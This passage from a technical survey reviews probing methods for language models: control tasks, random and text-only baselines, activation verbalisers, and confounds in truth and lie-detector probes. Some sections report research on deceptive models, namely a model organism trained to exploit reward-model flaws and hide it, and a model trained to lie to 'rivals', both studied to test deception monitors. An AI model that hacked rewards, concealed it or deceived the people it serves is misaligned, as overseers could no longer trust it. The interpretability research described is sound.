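Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) kept the original design in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. They probed RoBERTa for 17 parts of speech and gave each word a fixed random label for the control. Their probe, which had a hidden layer, scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control. Guessing among 17 equally common labels would give about 6%, so here the control did detect memorising. They stopped training on the control after as many steps as the real task had taken, so the 63% shows how much the probe could memorise in that time,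 and more steps might have raised it.

Researchers still cover control tasks when they teach and review probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability, has a separate section on them.

### A control task for a truth probe

Whole statements rarely repeat, so a control task for a truth probe has to tie its random labels to a part of the statement that does repeat. In a dataset of statements like "The city of Lyon is in France", it could give each country a random label and apply that label to every statement ending with that country. In the table, France gets "false" and China gets "true". The last column shows labels shuffled statement by statement.

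| Statement | Used for | Truth | Label tied to country | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | training | true | false | true |
| Baghdad is in China | training | false | true | true |
| Shanghai is in China | training | true | true | false |
| Wuhan is in China | test | true | true | false |
| Mumbai is in France | test | false | false | true |

A probe that has memorised the country labels correctly classifies both test statements in the fourth column. No probe can learn anything useful from the fifth column. For a deception probe, the repeated item might be the scenario, the system prompt or the position of a token in the response.

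There are far fewer countries than components in an activation, so a linear probe has enough parameters to fit any assignment of labels to countries. If the activations make the country easy to recognise, the probe will probably score high on this control. A high score would show only that the truth probe could have memorised countries. It is more useful to design the data so that memorising countries doesn't help. Researchers can keep all statements about a country on the same side of the train-test split, as Azaria and Mitchell did with whole topics. They can also balance the data, as Marks and Tegmark did, so that "ends in China" no longer predicts the label.

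Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to statements about Spanish words. Transfer to such unrelated material is even stronger evidence against memorisation, and no control task is needed to rule it out.

### Position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built structured controls for linear probes on two modern models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activation at each token in the chain and inserted it into another run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. They then trained a linear probe for each of 25 tasks to predict this label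 from the activation alone.

Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could identify an activation's position and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls. The first assigns one random label to all activations at the same position, so a probe has to identify the position and memorise its label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but makes it random which questions are labelled as successes. The table shows the average AUROC over the 25 tasks.

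| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random position labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The probes can partly memorise labels for positions, since 0.615 and 0.599 are clearly above chance. But with the real success rates by position, they reach only 0.552 and 0.532. These values are close to 0.5, like the accuracies in the geography study, but here they are informative because a probe that could exploit position would have scored higher. Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 probes. The lowest value is 0.042, for Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes, and that probe's AUROC on the real labels is only 0.524.

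Activations from one chain resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas also put all activations from a question into the same fold of a five-fold split, which kept them from appearing in both the training and test data. They chose each probe's penalty without using the fold on which they tested it. They also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The average AUROC fell to 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, but it was above chance for 587 of the 600 task pairs in each model. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.518 and 0.507 on the other tasks.

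This rules out position as the main explanation, and the split by question rules out memorised questions. A probe could still be detecting how easy a question is. Activations from easy questions may recover the answer more often at every position, and shuffling labels across questions destroys that pattern, so a probe that detects difficulty would have positive within-position selectivity. That would be a confound rather than memorisation, and it would need its own control.

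The probe's weights also depended on which questions were in the training set. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe, one for each held-out fold, and compared the two least similar. The median cosine between their weight vectors was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction. For the difference of means, it was 0.99 in both models. A probe's held-out score can therefore be valid even though its direction depends partly on the training sample.

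### Random weights and readers that see only text

A researcher who can't find a suitable repeated item can still use an untrained model for comparison. This baseline can be high for dependency edges as well as for tagging. A bilinear probe found the right parent 79.9% of the time using representations from an untrained LSTM, compared with 89.7% using ELMo's first layer.

A random network is a more useful baseline for a truth probe. It preserves much of the wording of a statement but has never learned that Lyon is in France. If a probe on such a network separates true from false statements about unseen cities, the wording alone must be enough to predict the answers. A low score is weaker evidence that the wording doesn't predict them, because words may be harder to recognise in the random network's activations than in a trained model's, as they were in GPT-2. The baseline can therefore underestimate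 what the same probe could memorise from the trained model.

Another substitute is to compare the probe with a classifier or language model that sees only the text. This is similar to measuring the gain over a control function, but with the full text in place of a word vector. An activation can't contain more information about a property than the text from which the model computed it. A text-only baseline may still do worse in practice, especially if the property concerns the probed model and not the text. For example, any good language model can tell from text that Paris is in France, but not necessarily whether a particular activation will correct another model's answer.

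*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) makes this comparison for methods that use a language model to describe activations in words. A target model reads a text, and a second model, the verbaliser, receives the target's activations and answers a question about them. For instance, the target reads a text about the United States, and the verbaliser must name the currency. The baseline is the same kind of model as the verbaliser, but it receives the text instead of the activations. The table gives the share of correct answers across six such tasks.

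| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (one activation, no training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning (all activations from a layer, trained) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though an answer counted as correct if patching the activation into any of the layers tried produced it. On average, the activations gave neither method an advantage over the text.

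Millicent Li and colleagues also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama without access to the activations. This Llama averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as the trained verbaliser. The verbaliser did better than the Llama on questions about athletes and worse on questions about which country a food comes from. So these tests cannot distinguish a verbaliser that extracts the target model's knowledge from one that recovers the text and answers from its own knowledge.

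### When the reader is a language model

The control-task objection is therefore much stronger for verbalisers than for linear probes. A linear probe has to learn every association from its labelled examples, whereas a verbaliser starts with most of the target's knowledge. If an activation encodes only that the text is about Lyon, the verbaliser can add that Lyon is in France. Splitting the data does not help, because this knowledge does not come from the verbaliser's training on activations. To test whether answers came from the activations or from the verbaliser's own knowledge, Li and colleagues used models with different knowledge. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the target lacked, it often made up answers from that knowledge.

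Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a recent and ambitious example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser to describe an activation h in words and a reconstructor to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. After a warm-up on summaries of text, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is

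1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the average and 1 if it is always right. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

No human supplies the right answer, so the verbaliser has no labels to memorise. But the objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. The descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs were longer, so the verbaliser couldn't copy a whole input, though it sometimes quoted sentences from it.

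The descriptions also contained many false claims about the input, and training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. A human can check these claims against the text, but the verbaliser's claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check.

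Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions of beliefs change when they should. Claude Opus 4.6 should suspect a test less often when the prompt looks more realistic, and making prompts more realistic did tend to reduce mentions of testing. However, a verbaliser that recovered the prompt and assessed its realism would show the same effect. More convincingly, with the prompt unchanged, mentions of testing rose when the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it.

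The text-only comparison is mostly missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests with known answers. They use these tests to compare autoencoders with each other, not to show that reading activations is necessary.

Their audit of a model organism comes closer to such a comparison. The organism was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents described flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. The organism exploited these flaws and concealed this. An auditing agent with an autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without access to the organism's training data, and it did better than agents without an autoencoder. Some of the descriptions named the Oxford study.

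The autoencoder's training data did not mention the study, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained some information from those documents. What it produced about the study may have come from the activations or from those weights. Starting the verbaliser from the original Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish these possibilities, because that model's weights would contain nothing about the study. Differences between layers provide some evidence that the activations matter. Autoencoders for a layer just before the middle of the organism produced terms related to reward models, while those for a later layer mentioned only individual biases, although both started from the same organism.

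## Do truth probes read truth or something that goes along with it?

A probe can pass every test for memorisation and still read the wrong property. If another property also separates the true statements in the training data from the false ones, a probe that reads that property fits the labels as well as one that reads truth. Held-out statements from the same source don't expose the mistake, because the two properties agree there as well. Plausibility and common belief are obvious candidates for this other property.

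### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a model's activations have only two components. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the statement pairs a city with its own country and −2 if it does not. A researcher trains a probe on affirmed statements (the first two rows below) and tests it on negated ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
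|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Lyon is in China (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Lyon is not in China (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Lyon is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference of means and a logistic regression trained on the first two rows both give the direction (1, 2). This direction classifies every affirmed statement correctly, even when the city and country are new to the probe, so splitting the data by country would not reveal a problem. But it gets every negated statement wrong, because a matching city and country make an affirmed statement true and a negated one false, and this model represents the match more strongly than the truth. If the researcher trains on all four rows, the second component averages out and the difference of means points along (1, 0), which classifies every row correctly.

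More generally, let truth shift the first component by g and the match shift the second by k. The probe trained on affirmed statements gives a true statement a score of g² + k² if it is affirmed and g² − k² if it is negated. On negated statements, the probe therefore ranks true ones above false ones if g is larger than k, performs at chance if they are equal, and ranks true ones below false ones if k is larger.

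### Negation in real models

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmed statements, failed on negated ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, according to their shorter paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

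Lennart Bürger and colleagues replied in *Truth is Universal* that the failure has a simple geometric explanation. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmed statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmed statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the example above, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), although the paper does not claim that t_P represents a match between the things a statement mentions.

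They estimated both directions by least squares from statements on six topics. In LLaMA 3 8B, scores along t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 for affirmed and negated statements together. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmed statements and close to 0 for negated ones. When they added German translations and statements joined with "and" or "or", they found no other direction of similar importance.

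Bürger and colleagues built a detector by combining the general truth direction with one that separates affirmed from negated statements. It reached 93.9% accuracy on topics held out of training, but ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement reached 94.6%, so balanced training data matters more here than the detector's special design. The detector did better on role-play, correctly classifying 93.8% of 104 clear-cut lies and truthful replies, against 79% for logistic regression. In one scenario, an estate agent hides a termite problem from a buyer. The prompt mentions the termites, so a probe could also catch this lie by detecting that the reply contradicts the prompt.

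Bürger and colleagues also found that, after removing both t_G and t_P from the activations, they could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities. This probe failed on other topics. Evidently, something specific to cities goes along with truth, and a probe trained only on cities can rely on it.

### Larger models

Marks and Tegmark noticed that truth probes carried over better between datasets in larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this for negation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

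Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for an inconsistency in the models. The formula above suggests that both groups are partly right. A probe trained on affirmed statements always mixes truth with a signal that flips with negation, but this does no harm if the model represents truth more strongly than that signal. However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that succeeds on a topic may be only slightly better than chance.

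They also ran the random-network baseline. On a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. On the trained model, all four types reached 1.0. So the probes needed something the model had learned in training, though we can't tell from the labels alone whether it is truth.

### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, using the rule that the probabilities of opposite answers add up to 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this rule doesn't single out truth, because a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can obey it.

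The proof is short. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it does not. The feature could be whether the question mentions a banana. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability p(x⁺) = h(q) and the "No" version p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its consistency loss is

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

The probe's confidence loss is also zero, because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0, so the probe has the lowest possible loss. Its answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h(q), so it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention a banana.

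This theorem is about the loss, and doesn't show that a linear probe can compute h from real activations or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it included Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. A logistic regression trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain information about the review.

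Each contrast pair in this experiment has one text that repeats Alice's word and one that contradicts it, so exactly one text agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only be detecting whether the text's word matches Alice's, without representing anyone's opinion.

In a subtler version, the prompt shows Alice answering questions about the topic of a text. She is always right except about companies, where she gives wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. She has not yet answered the final question, so a probe can't find her answer just by comparing words. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer when the final text was about a company. The other two methods mostly gave the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to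 persist in more sophisticated methods, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many groups believe.

### Does a better score mean hidden knowledge?

Probes have often been more accurate than the same model's answers, which some researchers took as a sign that models encode knowledge their answers don't reflect. Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, attributed much of this advantage to better calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. When a model is uncertain, the phrasing of a question may bias it towards "yes". A probe trained on labelled answers can correct for that bias and get more of the uncertain cases right, even if the model has no firm internal answer that contradicts its output.

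Asking a model directly can also be a strong alternative to probing. Anthropic asked models whether their own statements were truthful, including lies it had fine-tuned them to tell, and got an average AUROC of 0.82. Its best technique, which put the question to a model fine-tuned for honesty, raised this only to 0.88.

### From statements to answers

If a probe reads truth, it should work on answers to questions as well as on statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. The probes transferred to both, and on MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Results were almost the same whether the worked examples in the prompt were all correct or mostly wrong.

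For TriviaQA, the model generated 20 answers to each question, of which 55.3% were right. A probe accepted 80.3% of these answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected ones were. The probe is useful as a filter, but it still accepted many wrong answers.

Azizian and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but generally not to biology or mathematics. Neither a probe trained on six datasets nor the best weighted sum of those datasets' separate probes worked well on the seventh.

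They call the probes nearly orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between them is below 0.5, which is a loose definition. Qwen's activations have 3,584 components, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore count as nearly orthogonal even though it is far too high to be a coincidence.

A low cosine between two logistic regression probes also doesn't show that the model has two truth directions. In the earlier example with Europe and Asia, logistic regression found (1, −1) instead of the truth direction (1, 0) because (1, −1) cancels an unrelated feature. With a third component, truth could lie along (1, 0, 0) in two tasks with different unrelated features, so that one probe finds (1, −1, 0) and the other finds (1, 0, −1). Their cosine is 0.5, and neither probe works on the other task because it doesn't cancel that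 task's unrelated feature.

Still, other evidence favours separate directions. Azizian and colleagues found that summing the seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, as expected if the probes hardly interfere with one another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for a science exam, a biology exam and TruthfulQA in five models. Most pairs have a cosine below 0.17, and none exceeds 0.31.

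The difference in data probably explains much of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues trained on statements that people had written to be clearly true or clearly false, and the wrong answers in MMLU didn't come from the model either. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the model itself chose every wrong answer. If the model believes a wrong answer, a probe that reads belief will classify it as true. To predict such errors, a probe must use other clues, such as signs that the model is unsure or that the question is hard, and these may well differ between arithmetic and trivia. The two groups therefore measured different properties, though both use the word "truth".

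### Allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a confound in using truth probes to catch lies. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

| Trial | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
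| Rival | 1 | 0 |

These are the same four cells as in the negation example, with the rival in place of "not". On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same label, so training a probe for either one on those trials gives the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so if that probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. To separate the answer from the symbol, he had the model reply with one of two letters whose meaning changed on every trial. A probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs. This low score did not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe trained on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 at the same layer. The first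 probe had ranked trials by something like the answer the model was supposed to give.

The labels don't determine which of the two a probe will read. One version of Llama 3.1 8B also lied to every rival, and its ally-trained probe scored 0.056. When trained with different settings, the model gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, and the ally-trained probe scored 0.815.

Even the wording of the instruction used in training can change a probe's results. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on the game, several different instructions to deceive rivals. For one of them, he compared two probes trained on ally trials, one under that instruction and the other under a reference instruction. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Across all 14 instructions, retraining the probe each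 time gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who retrained the probe for each prompt could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

The mixed probe scored perfectly, but it was trained on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the value, it may read a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a harder version, in which the model has to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on an inferred value through layer 16 and read it perfectly only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying. But when he applied a probe from the stated version to the inferred one without retraining, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, so even the mixed probe had not found a direction for truth in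 general. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not be available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving.

### Wizards and flat-earthers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tests truth probes much more harshly. Three models played 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered 1,486 questions on which a character's beliefs conflict with reality, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it matches the character's beliefs.

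In this data, the system prompt gives the label away. Every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", and every false one follows an instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt and ran the probes on the result. They added three tests in which truth runs against one suspected confound:

- Likelihood: the prompt shows a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, so the model expects another wrong answer.
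- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may say what she likes.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer's own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
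|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, reading vector | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with motives for honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
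| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, where a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The second column removes that clue, and the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" drops from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually ranks the flat-earther's answer above the true one. This can happen when the instructions in a probe's training data give away the label, but some probes trained on such data, like the reading vector, held up better.

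On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?". That probe scored 0.956, but the score means little because the same probe ranked every pair backwards on persona belief. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.070, which is surprising because its training data contained no instructions to obey or disobey, so the confound has no obvious source in its labels. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that the confound comes from the model. Companies train their models to be honest and to follow instructions, so the model may represent dishonest and disobedient replies in similar ways.

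The new probe is trained on the same kinds of statement as the chat version, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" to every question, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the training data labels "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. These questions supply the missing combinations, as negated statements and rival trials did. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are expected, because its training data included cases where truth conflicted with both. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because it was not trained on any. This score stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models.

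There are probably more confounds to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. None of the three suspected confounds explains that failure.

### Truth, belief, opinion or the expected answer

A truth probe may instead be reading the answer that the context asks for, which is the easiest of the rival explanations to rule out. Researchers can write prompts that ask for a false answer, include them in the training data with the correct labels, and test the probe on new prompts of this kind. Probes trained without such prompts often follow the context, as they did with rivals and with the compliance test. If the model answers honestly throughout a probe's training data, the probe's builder has little reason to call it a truth probe rather than a probe for the expected answer.

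A probe can't read truth in the strict sense. Activations depend only on the text and the model's weights, so if a model has learned a falsehood and holds it without any sign of doubt, a probe can't detect the error from its activations. At most, a probe can read what the model treats as true. Von Klinski and colleagues make this explicit by defining lies relative to the ordinary assistant's answers. But they discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so truth and the model's belief agree throughout their data.

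Separating the model's belief from common opinion is harder. Bao and colleagues admit that their probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief. Zou and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, are some evidence that their vectors don't simply track popular opinion. But the text that models learn from also contains corrections to these misconceptions, so the vectors may have tracked what careful sources say. To tell this apart from the model's own belief, researchers would need reliably labeled statements on which a model has good reason to disagree with those sources.

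## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Even if a probe reads what a model treats as true, that information may be a by-product that doesn't affect what the model writes, like the sentence length that Adi and colleagues' probes recovered. In 2020, researchers began to test for this in two ways. They trained networks on data where a property was useless and checked whether probes still found it, and they deleted properties from a trained model to see whether its predictions got worse.

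### A property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From the 392,702 training pairs of a standard dataset, they made a control dataset of the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They built similar control datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equal-sized samples of the full dataset, where these properties vary.

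They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict each property from the networks' sentence vectors. Like Conneau and colleagues, they used different target words in the probes' training and test sentences. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property varies in the network's training data | Property never varies |
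|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probes could read tense just as well from a network that did not need it for its task. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the LSTM on the full dataset with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was almost the same for networks that could use tense (63.8%) as for those that could not (63.1%). The probes may have relied on other verbs in the sentence, since "had" and "were" often accompany a past-tense main verb.

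The control probably still included some present-tense sentences, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues only 89.4% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network reads two strings of letters and decides whether they start with the same letter. Half of the strings, chosen at random, contain a "c" somewhere after the first letter. The "c" is irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it well above chance. When the researchers shrank the network's vectors, the probes' accuracy fell while accuracy on the task held steady. Networks apparently keep information they don't need when their vectors are large enough to hold it.

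This argument applies less neatly to language models, because a network that has to predict all kinds of text can make some use of almost any property. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network actually uses a particular one.

### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction that the probe reads, and trained another probe on what was left. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, one deletion step is

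h′ = h − (w·h)w

Removing a probe's direction w from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score w·h is 2, and the step gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Every activation scores 0 along w after this step, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. With more than two classes, the step removes one direction per class. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the step until a linear probe beat guessing the most common label by no more than one percentage point.

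Deleting hundreds of directions might damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the team also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for BERT's last layer in per cent. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy with nothing removed is about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
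|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predict the 45 part-of-speech tags and the starts of phrases with similar accuracy. Removing information about the tags lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions does, while removing information about the starts of phrases does not lower it. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction has an absolute value below 0.1, with a p-value of 0.87. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about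 0.89 to be significant, so the contrast between individual properties is better evidence than the correlation.

The row for dependency labels is weak evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 components. Removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing as many random directions is nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 tags and 92.7% for the 45 tags, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so that deletion had destroyed other information too.

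The phrase boundaries may also matter earlier in the network. Deleting information about where phrases start at layers 5 and 7 made BERT somewhat worse at predicting a hidden word. On this task, the 12 tags mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read them accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer where a property is easiest to read is not always the layer where deleting it does the most harm. But deletions in early layers are hard to interpret, because they remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from the rest.

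### When deletion removes the wrong thing

Removal tests also depend on the probe. If the probe's direction includes features other than the property, deleting that direction removes them too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the probe doesn't need those features. They assumed that the property has its own components in the activation, separate from those for the model's task, and that these components alone are enough to predict the property perfectly.

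In a small example of their result, the first component of an activation encodes a concept, such as whether a text contains a negation word, and is positive if the concept is present. The second encodes the answer to the model's task, and the model uses only that component's sign.

| Concept | Task answer | Activation | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
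| present | no | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| absent | yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| absent | no | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

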